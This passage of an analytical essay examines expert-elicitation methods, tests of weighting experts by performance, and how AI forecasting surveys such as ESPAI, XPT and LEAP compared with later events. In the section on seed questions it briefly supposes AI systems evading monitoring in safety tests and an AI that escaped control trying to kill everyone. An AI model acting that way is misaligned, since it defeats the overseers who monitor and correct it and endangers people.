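The organisers of a small panel spend far more effort on each person. They write a document that defines the quantities, try out the questions on one or two specialists and train the experts in giving probabilities. In a joint European and American study of nuclear accidents, the training typically took two days. Two analysts, one who knows about probability and one who knows the subject, then meet each expert individually for two to three hours. A typical study takes one to three person-months. Preparing an IDEA study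 takes two weeks to four months, and collecting the answers takes another two to six weeks.

The median ESPAI respondent finished the whole questionnaire in about 16 minutes. A classical-model session of two to three hours with twenty questions would allow six to nine minutes per question. For the IDEA protocol, Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. Over seven hours, that would allow 21 to 28 minutes per question, more than the median ESPAI respondent spent on the whole questionnaire.

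In total, though, ESPAI used more expert time. At 16 minutes each, its respondents gave about 740 hours. Eight experts who trained for two eight-hour days and then spent three hours each on the elicitation would give about 150, so the same time could have supplied nearly five such panels. Panels with time to study the question might well have been more useful for estimating when human-level AI will arrive, though they could not have replaced the survey as a measure of opinion.

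Small panels also leave a better record of their reasoning. In the classical model, experts write down how they reached their answers, and the organisers publish these explanations. They also publish the experts' names, but not who gave which answer, so that someone who works for a drug company can contradict the company's official position. A survey can include a comment box, but nobody can question thousands of respondents about what they wrote. If an expert on a small panel expects human-level AI by 2035 because she assumes that computing power will keep growing at its current rate, a reader can check that assumption.

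Selection bias is harder to remove. Cooke and Goossens find experts by asking a few specialists to name knowledgeable people, then asking those people the same question, until no new names come up. The Institute for Security and Technology recruited its national security professionals in much the same way. Both methods risk selection bias because people tend to name colleagues who think as they do. Seed questions can reveal which panel members are badly calibrated, but not what experts nobody named would have said.

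## What validation studies show about weighting experts by performance

Experts who do well on seed questions tend to do well on other questions from the same study, so giving them more weight usually produces a better combined forecast than counting everyone equally. In a comparison published in 2019, weighting by performance did better in 42 of 49 panels, on subjects such as volcanoes, infections and airport safety. No comparable test seems to exist for long-range forecasts about AI.

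### Scoring on the questions that set the weights

In 2008, Cooke and Goossens compared three ways of combining answers in the 45 panels of the Delft database: performance weights, equal weights, and relying on the best-scoring expert alone. Each panel had 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seed questions. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of the 45 panels and scored highest of the three in 27.

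This was an in-sample test: the same questions were used to set the weights and to judge the result. Such a test overstates the accuracy of any method that picks the best performers. Suppose eight people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. The best of them will get about seven right on average, and an analyst who scores that person on the same ten tosses will mistake them for a good forecaster. On the next ten tosses, the same person will get about five right on average. An out-of-sample test avoids this problem by using questions that were not used to set the weights.

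Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested performance weights out of sample. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and used them to forecast the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 panels. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would have about a one-in-five chance of winning in at least nine.

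Most of these comparisons may also be biased towards performance weighting, because they use the combined score, calibration multiplied by information, which is the same formula that sets the weights.

### Holding some questions back

Analysts can seldom wait for the real answers, because people consult expert panels about things nobody can measure yet. They can instead cross-validate, by setting the weights with some of the seed questions and scoring the forecasts on the rest.

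In his reply to Clemen, *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008), Cooke split the seed questions of 13 panels in half and used each half to forecast the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 runs. Cooke puts the probability of so many wins by chance at 0.0012, but the binomial formula gives 0.0047. That is still small, but the 26 runs are not independent tests, because they come in pairs that share the same experts.

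Cooke also argued that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain why with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the second's weight. The combined chance of tails is then

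$$\tfrac{4}{5}\times 0.2 + \tfrac{1}{5}\times 0.8 = 0.32,$$

so the forecast gives only 32% to the result that the analyst left out. The same happens with every toss. The example depends on an exact tie, however. After eight heads and two tails from a fair coin, leaving out one toss would barely change the weights, and the test would make them look better than they are. In ordinary data the bias is probably much smaller than in the example.

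Other researchers have since repeated the comparison. Colson and Cooke describe two studies by Lin and Cheng that also left out one question at a time. The first, of 28 panels, found a significant advantage for performance weights, but the second, of 40, did not. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every way of dividing the seed questions. Colson and Cooke applied a corrected version of that team's program to 33 newer panels, focusing on divisions that used 80% of the questions to set the weights. With ten seed questions there are 45 such divisions, and the panel's result is the average over all of them. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended this analysis to 49 panels with 516 experts.

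| Test | Panels | Size of panels | Questions used for scoring | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and Goossens, 2008 | 45 | 4–77 experts, 5–55 seed questions | The same ones that set the weights | 44 of 45 |
| Clemen, 2008 | 14 | A selection from the same database | One at a time | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke, 2008 | 13 | At least 16 seed questions | The other half | 20 of 26 runs |
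| Lin and Cheng, 2009 | 40 | From the same database | One at a time | No significant difference |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | 62 | Up to 22 seed questions, after splitting the largest panels | Every possible division | 45 of 62 |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | 33 | 4–21 experts, 7–17 seed questions | The remaining 20% | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 4–21 experts, 8–48 seed questions | The remaining 20% | 42 of 49 |

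Many of these tests reuse the same panels, so the rows can't be combined into one large sample. But 42 wins in 49 independent panels would happen by chance only about once in 5.5 million tries.

Cooke devised the classical model and helped write several of the favourable studies, while studies by other researchers have had more mixed results. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites three studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. Colson and Cooke reply that Lin and Cheng's scores differ from those of the standard software, and that they checked their own program against that software. The data from the older panels are public, so someone without a stake in the method could settle much of the disagreement.

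### How large the gain is

In Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, testing performance weights on the same questions used to set them exaggerated their benefit. The combined score was typically 3.36 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights on those questions, but 1.44 times as high on the questions held back. The ratio for single panels ranged from 0.44 for one on surgical procedures to 7.5 for one on errors by flight crews. In the 49 panels of 2019, the typical ratio was 1.63, and equal weights did better in seven panels.

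Most of the gain behind the ratio of 1.63 comes from narrower ranges, so it doesn't mean that forecasts were 63% more accurate. Calibration gets slightly worse. In the 2019 panels, the average out-of-sample calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Someone who has to choose a single design, such as the height of a sea wall, may accept worse calibration for narrower ranges, but wider ranges may be better for avoiding a missed catastrophe.

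Closeness to the true answer is a more neutral measure, because the classical model does not reward it. Eggstaff and colleagues found that the median of the performance-weighted forecast was closer than that of the equal-weighted forecast in 74% of 75 million out-of-sample predictions. These predictions all come from overlapping splits of the data from 62 panels, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. Cooke mentions an earlier experiment that found no significant difference on this measure.

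Cooke and colleagues found that the best performance-weighted forecasts had errors 37% smaller than a plain average of the experts' middle values. They report this as 58% closer to the truth because the plain average's errors were about 1.58 times as large. Averaging the experts' whole probability distributions with equal weights, which requires no test of the experts, and then taking the middle value already reduced the errors by about 22%. Performance weights reduced the remaining errors by a further 18%. These figures also seem to come from the same questions that set the weights, so the gain on new questions may be smaller.

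### Few good experts, and sometimes none

In the 2019 panels, 133 of the 516 experts (26%) passed the calibration test at the usual 5% level. Calleo rescored 453 experts from 45 older panels and found that 75% failed. Good experts fail too often when seed questions share a common cause, but 52.5% still fail even if related questions are assumed to carry only half as much information as independent ones.

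Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled each panel's answers 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert's answers came from a random mix of real experts. If real experts differed only by luck, about two or three of the 49 panels should have had a higher average calibration score than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. This suggests that some experts are consistently better than others at judging their own uncertainty, but a shared surprise can produce the same pattern. If every true answer turns out higher than expected, an expert who habitually guesses high will look consistently skilled.

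Performance weighting improves most on equal weighting when a panel includes a very well-calibrated expert. In the 2019 panels, its combined score was 2.1 times that of equal weighting when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times otherwise. The method can also give one expert most of the weight when everyone has done badly. In a panel on political violence that Calleo reanalysed, all 15 experts who answered every seed question had calibration scores below 0.001, but the classical model still gave 98% of the weight to one of them.

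That concentration comes largely from the cut-off for calibration scores. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions and tested their combined forecasts on 40 new ones. With the usual cut-off, the effective number of experts fell below two, and the forecasts were between 6% better and 1% worse than with equal weights. Without a cut-off, the effective number was about three or four, and performance weights reduced the error score by 16% to 19%. Colson and Cooke had found the cut-off valuable, but mainly in-sample, where relying on a single expert looks best. In the 2019 panels, the out-of-sample gain was still larger where one expert got all the weight, so the matter isn't settled. But the simulation suggests a cautious compromise of reducing the influence of bad performers without relying entirely on one good one.

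### The ice-sheet panels

Estimating how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea by 2100 is a lot like forecasting human-level AI. The outcome won't be known for decades, the physical models leave out important processes, and governments have to plan anyway. Bamber and Aspinall (2013) and Bamber and colleagues (2019) both used the classical model to study the question.

Colson and Cooke report scores for the first panel, which had 10 experts and 11 seed questions. Equal weights scored 0.49 for calibration and 0.52 for information, for a combined score of 0.25. The standard performance weights gave everything to one expert, who had slightly worse calibration (0.40) but much narrower ranges (information 1.55), for a combined score of 0.62. A variant that lets the weights differ from question to question scored 0.64. In-sample, both versions scored more than twice as high as equal weights.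 But when Colson and Cooke held back 20% of the questions, the standard version scored 12% lower than equal weights, and it also did worse at almost every other split they tried.

De Vries and van de Wal re-examined the first study in 2015 and combined the answers by averaging the experts' percentiles instead. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke replied that this method produces overconfident results. Cooke and colleagues illustrate the problem with two experts. One is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and the other is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their percentiles gives a range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and contains nothing that either considers likely. Averaging their probabilities instead spreads the forecast over both ranges. When Bamber and his co-authors averaged percentiles on the 33 newer panels, the result failed the calibration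 test in 18.

The reply is convincing about percentiles. ESPAI's published curve averages probabilities, so it avoids this mistake. But the reply doesn't address the separate worry that one expert could determine the ice-sheet result.

The second panel was larger, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, and its organisers spent more time agreeing on the seed questions than writing them. Its weights were still unstable. Cooke and colleagues calculated them using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 seed questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of those eight it ranged from none to all of the weight, depending on which three questions were left out. People planning coastal defences have to use the particular combination of experts that a panel ends up with, but Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general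 and not that combination.

### Structured judgment about AI risks

Researchers have begun to use structured methods, mostly IDEA and Delphi, to assess AI risks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports a small early study. The organisers showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task that an imaginary language model could solve on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The experts then estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed in developing and deploying malware.

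Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of complete attacks on this basis. Each combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance of success and the damage done. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited, nine agreed to take part, and they worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the online discussion between the two rounds. Estimating all ten factors at five levels of AI ability would have required 50 estimates from each expert, so the organisers skipped factors that were already near certain.

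A language model playing five imaginary experts supplied estimates for all nine scenarios, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. Its probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but it predicted smaller increases than they did in quantities such as the number of attackers. In the scenario models, the best AI systems of 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions.

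None of the six steps in their method scores the experts on questions with known answers. This matters because the models multiply estimates together. If an attack has $n$ necessary steps, its chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{step } i \mid \text{earlier steps succeed}).$$

If an attack has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 33%. An expert who is slightly too pessimistic about defences and estimates 90% for each step gets 59%, nearly twice as much. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the effect of a consistent bias grows with every step. Seed questions could reveal such a bias. Murray and colleagues already take their starting figures from past attacks, so they could use some of these as seed questions by asking experts to estimate them before seeing them.

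*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity panels can consult decades of data on breaches and software flaws, whereas biosecurity panels mostly have to reason about attacks that have never happened. It therefore recommends training participants in calibration. Training may help with overconfidence in general, but nobody can check whether it has improved estimates about unprecedented attacks.

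Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did not weight experts by performance in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the largest recent study. They questioned 272 experts in three Delphi rounds in late 2025. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. Saeri and colleagues say the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

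The forecasts are at least short enough to test. All 24 risks received more than 5% even in a scenario with extra precautions, so without them the averages imply at least

$$18\times 0.10 + 6\times 0.05 = 2.1$$

expected catastrophes by late 2030. This total doesn't depend on whether the risks are independent, although a single disaster could count under several headings. The bar is lower than the word "catastrophe" suggests, because a loss of more than $100 billion qualifies as well as a million deaths. It also includes intangible harms such as damage to democratic norms, and judges in 2030 could easily disagree about whether those had occurred.

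More organisations will probably need such estimates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the European Union's code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced AI models to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling but does not define them. Their list of unsolved problems, written after a workshop with 22 experts, includes how to question experts and how to validate the resulting models.

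### From next year's benchmarks to the distant future

Seed questions about AI are easy to write when the target is in the near future. A panel forecasting next year's most powerful training run could first forecast chip shipments, data-centre construction and benchmark scores over the next six months, which requires much the same knowledge. Still, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* identifies the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes as one of the field's main weaknesses.

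Asking more questions will not fully solve this if one trend drives all the answers. In Calleo's model, if any two seed questions have a correlation of at least $\rho$, then any number of them is worth fewer than

$$\frac{3.68}{\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.25, the ceiling is about 15. With 0.5, which is easy to imagine for a batch of AI benchmarks, it is seven. A hundred benchmark questions could then tell the analyst less about the experts than the eight to ten unrelated questions of an old-fashioned panel.

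It is harder to make sure that the calibration questions are relevant. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to groups of language models, with separate weights for each subject. A single set of weights for every subject also worked well when a model's quality was about the same across subjects. Not every expert is so consistent. An engineer may forecast benchmark scores very well because she knows which models are about to come out, but that knowledge helps little with a question about 2060.

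Weighting experts by an irrelevant test can be worse than not testing them. Suppose eight experts are equally good on the target question and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. The variance of their average is then

$$\frac{1+7\times 0.3}{8} \approx 0.39$$

of one person's, so its typical error is about 62% as large. If the seed questions reveal nothing about skill on the target, giving all the weight to the top scorer throws this benefit away and makes the typical error about 1.6 times as large as the plain average's. For the choice to pay off, the top scorer's error on the target would have to be at least 38% smaller than a typical colleague's. A strong link between the two kinds of question could justify that bet, but there is no evidence of one for AI forecasts that run for decades.

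Experts' overconfidence may carry over from seed questions to long-range forecasts better than their knowledge does. If an expert's ranges miss seven of ten answers about next year's AI systems, the organisers have reason to distrust her narrow range for 2060, even if they can't tell who has the best forecast. The most defensible use of seed questions on an AI panel is therefore to give less weight to people who fail badly and roughly equal weight to everyone else. The organisers could also publish the equally weighted result, so that readers can see how much difference the weighting made.

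For human extinction, even this modest use depends on an untested assumption. A panel could break the question into steps and find seed questions for the early ones, such as how often AI systems will evade monitoring in next year's safety tests. But no seed question resembles later steps such as whether an AI system that had escaped control would try to kill everyone and whether it could. Most of the disagreement about extinction may be about those later steps. For consciousness, even the early steps have no relevant seed questions.

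## How forecasts about AI have compared with events

Most AI forecasts that can now be checked were too cautious about mathematics, coding and writing. Those that clearly expected too much were mostly about robots, games and how much AI tools would help people at work. In the most striking case, respondents to ESPAI 2023 gave even odds that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by 2050, and AI systems did so in 2026. These results help us judge short-range forecasts of progress, but so far they have done little to settle who is right about extinction.

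### Milestones from the 2023 survey

In ESPAI 2023, each of the 39 narrower tasks counted as feasible once a leading lab "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to", even if no lab had done so. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave 33 of the 39 at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The table shows ten tasks, including five of the six that respondents expected to take longest. The date for the bestseller task comes from AI Impacts.

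| Task for an AI system | Date with a 50% chance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments, from scratch | By 2028 | Met |
| Download and fine-tune an open language model | By 2028 | Met |
| Write fiction good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | About 2030 | No known case |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | By 2033 | Met |
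| Find and patch a security flaw in popular open-source software | By 2033 | Met |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2035 | Probably met |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | Unmet |
| Carry out a study and write a paper fit for a leading AI conference | 2042 | Doubtful |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | Partly met |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2050 | Met |

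The software tasks are the easiest to judge. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Building a payment site or fine-tuning a model should be well within that range. The AI company Anthropic describes in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) how its Claude models proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after patching bugs they had found. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), published by QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a test much more difficult than the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates.

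It is less clear how accurate the forecasts about machine-learning research are. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Agents therefore seem able to replicate papers but not yet to write good original ones.

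In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which ESPAI named as examples for one of its milestones. On a strict reading, the proof doesn't meet that milestone, because the survey required the AI to work "without more input from humans". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end.

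Another result comes closer to meeting the milestone. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Since ESPAI asked only what a leading lab could do within a year, it would be hard to argue that the milestone has not been met.

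The theorem milestone was forecast to arrive five years before that one, but its wording makes it harder to meet. The AI must routinely choose theorems as well as prove them. The best-known AI results of 2026 all answer questions people had already posed.

### What an early arrival shows

If a 50% date is well judged, the event has an even chance of coming sooner, so one early arrival proves little. How early it comes matters more. Suppose the chance of solving a great mathematical problem had been the same every year, with even odds over 27 years. The chance of its happening in the first three years would then be

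$$1 - 0.5^{3/27} \approx 7\%.$$

If a panel were well calibrated, AI would still achieve about one task in 14 within the first ninth of the time the panel forecast. Among 39 tasks, that is about three.

A long run of misses in the same direction is harder to attribute to chance. If ten forecasts were unbiased and independent, the probability that all ten events would come early is about one in a thousand. But counting early and late arrivals can mislead when the forecast dates are still ahead. Every date in the table is 2028 or later, so any event that has happened by 2026 came early, and no event can be late yet, even if the panel was excellent.

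A fairer test compares the number of tasks that should have become feasible by now with the number that did. Under the same assumption of a constant yearly chance, the dates in the table imply that about two of the ten tasks should have become feasible within three years, but at least five did. The assumption is crude, and the ten tasks are not a random sample of the 39, because they include several with unusually clear evidence. They also depend on the same few models, so five early arrivals are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be. Still, the excess is large enough to suggest that respondents underestimated AI in code and mathematics.

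### Scorecards for the older surveys

Levermore (2023) applied this kind of test to the 2016 survey. He judged that 10 of its 32 milestones had happened within six and a half years, and estimated that the median forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts would have scored worse if respondents had made every date 1.5 times as distant, or brought every date forward by the same factor.

That is a good result for the overall pace. It is less impressive as evidence that researchers knew which tasks would come first. Levermore gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Someone who gave every milestone the same 31% chance, the share that actually happened, would have scored

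$$\tfrac{10}{32}\times\tfrac{22}{32} \approx 0.215.$$

Nobody knew that share in 2016, and Levermore rounded the forecasts in a way that made them look slightly worse. But the differences between tasks seem to have added very little. AI advanced faster than respondents expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander scored the 2016 and 2022 surveys, with judges helping to decide what counted. The table gives some of the median forecasts and the verdicts as of 2023.

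| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as people do | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

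Among the milestones forecast in 2016, Alexander counts six that came earlier than forecast and six that came later, although his table seems to contain at least seven late ones. Either way, the errors were fairly balanced. He found the accuracy "mind-boggling" until he looked at the 2022 answers, where nine milestones had come early and none late.

No milestone in that count could have been late, because the earliest forecast date in the 2022 survey was 2024, which had not passed when he scored it. His stronger evidence is that eight of the nine arrived when respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of arriving by then. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of 32 milestones should ever arrive that early.

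Some of the eight were not really forecasts, because the organisers had kept the 2016 list and AI had already met several of its milestones. Respondents expected an AI to master poker by 2027, for example, although one had beaten top professionals in 2019. They may have assumed that the question meant something harder. But ChatGPT came out a few months after the survey and, according to the judges, met five more milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years. This is a serious miss, though it is closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones because a single release met all five milestones.

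Alexander suspects that respondents, when asked for a date, often pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, such as five or ten. If they always did this, their predicted dates would have been six years later in 2022 than in 2016. If they had a firm view and learned nothing new, the dates would have stayed the same. The median date was three years later. If he is right, the 2016 respondents did well partly because "about six years away" happened to be true when they said it.

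Grace and colleagues compare 18 milestones across surveys of AI researchers and find that respondents gave later dates for 15 of them in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. Over the same period, the forecast date for human-level AI moved earlier. It is odd for researchers to expect human-level AI sooner but most of the individual milestones later, and this is another reason not to treat the dates as products of one consistent model.

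### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

Surveys collect opinions but give people little reason to change them. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tested whether months of argument would bring people's views closer together. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons made forecasts for dates from 2024 to 2100.

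Karger and colleagues ran the tournament in four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up entirely of experts or entirely of superforecasters. The organisers later merged these into mixed teams. In the last stage, participants could study another team's reasoning before giving their final answers.

The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would soon have answers. They could not check forecasts about 2100 in 2022, so for distant questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. They also offered prizes for explanations that others found persuasive. The table gives median forecasts on AI, including some that the Forecasting Research Institute later checked.

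| What the forecast was about | Experts on AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| The progress that occurred by 2025 on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
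| The progress that occurred by 2025 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| The progress that occurred by 2025 on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |

After four months, the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was still about eight times that of the superforecasters. Karger and colleagues found that few people had changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Paying people for accuracy can't do much when the question won't be settled this century. The two groups may also have started from different assumptions. A forecaster who starts from how rarely anything threatens the whole species needs very strong arguments to raise their estimate to 3%, while one who starts by imagining machines far smarter than people may need strong arguments to lower theirs that far.

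In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the questions that had resolved by 2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all subjects, but both groups underestimated progress in AI. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so in July 2025. On the four questions about AI progress, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, compared with 24.6% for experts.

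There is only weak evidence that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. The four questions covered related abilities, so they count for far less than four independent tests. When the institute compared individuals, those who had done well on short-range questions gave much the same estimates of long-range risk as those who had done badly. The short-range questions, which worked like seed questions, therefore gave no reason to favor either side.

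Two people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree completely about whether a very capable AI system would turn against its makers. Still, after these results, anyone who put the risk of extinction at 0.38% because such systems were probably many decades away has less reason to do so. Someone who expected fast progress all along, and thought extinction unlikely for other reasons, can keep the same estimate.

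### A panel that answers repeatedly

ESPAI questions a new sample in each round, so its organisers can rarely see whether individuals have changed their minds. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The organisers picked the experts for their standing in these fields, which lowers the risk of bias from who replies to a mass email but raises the risk of bias from the organisers' own choices.

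Most of the questions concern events that can be checked within a few years, and the institute rewards accuracy. One early forecast looks too cautious. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann proof meets that wording, so there is no need to settle how much humans guided the AI. Assuming a constant yearly chance, the forecast implied a probability of about 7% for the period in which the first such solution arrived.

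The Forecasting Research Institute ran the eighth wave of its expert survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much as the human. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the median year, if it happens at all, at 2050.

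The 2050 date assumes that the event occurs this century. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so their overall chance of the event by 2050 is roughly 80% of 50%, or 40%. Their other answers put three quarters of the conditional probability before 2065, which makes the unconditional 50% date around 2057. Multiplying one median by another is only a rough method. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier conditional date, 2047.

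This bar is lower than ESPAI's bar for high-level machine intelligence, which must also do physical work and cost less than human workers. Yet the LEAP experts' date is no earlier than ESPAI's 2047, even though they answered after two and a half more years of fast progress. Some of them may have allowed time for the panel to agree that AGI had arrived. Economists and policy specialists may also expect slower progress than the AI researchers in ESPAI.

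The panel's expectations have nonetheless risen. Members rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where 8 means the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 means the technology of a millennium. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Wave 8 also produced an unusually quick test. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and an AI system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given frequency. Panel members forecast the longest time horizon that any AI system would reach at 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

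On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the record had risen by 84% of the amount that the median expert expected by December.

The experts' forecast implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's 2025 estimate of the long-run trend. But the trend was speeding up, and by November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That estimate uses a 50% success rate and harder tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the forecast. If the 80% horizon grew at the same rate after May, though, it would have passed eight hours around October 2026. The median superforecaster had given even odds of that happening by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

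### Vote shares reported as probabilities

A panel's answers can change meaning when they are reported, as happened with a question in LEAP's first wave. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each one as "best matching" what had happened. *Introducing LEAP*, the public announcement, reported the answers as probabilities, stating that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

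*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. The share that a consistent respondent should expect for scenario $k$ is

$$E[S_k] = \sum_j P(j)\times s_{k\mid j},$$

where $P(j)$ is her probability that scenario $j$ comes true and $s_{k\mid j}$ is the share of the panel that would then choose $k$. This equals her probability for $k$ if everyone will recognise the true scenario. Otherwise it can be far off. Suppose she is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it slow and a quarter to call it rapid. She writes 25%, 50% and 25%, and a reader of the announcement would think that she sees a 25% chance of something she has ruled out.

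A co-author of the LEAP report, writing in a personal capacity, defended the format, arguing that forecasters can't be paid for accuracy on "rapid progress" without a way to decide whether it occurred, which a later vote of the panel provides. The co-author agreed that the results needed the words "best matching" and said that the report should explain the method. By early December 2025 the institute had changed both the report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the rapid scenario fits best.

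The critics had found a real error, so the correction was right. The voting method itself is sound if the question asks for a probability, as the AGI question in Wave 8 did by asking how likely a majority was to agree.

The same critique argued that respondents could not predict stagnation because even the slow scenario was so advanced. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less still had to choose "slow", and the three scenario descriptions could have raised estimates. The report's author replied that "best matching" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and that some panel members thought AI had already reached that scenario.

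A year later, parts of the slow scenario look too slow. In that scenario, AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems", which is no longer a good description of AI in mathematics. That doesn't refute the complaint about the question's design, because a question can push people toward an answer that later turns out to be right.

### When experts expected too much

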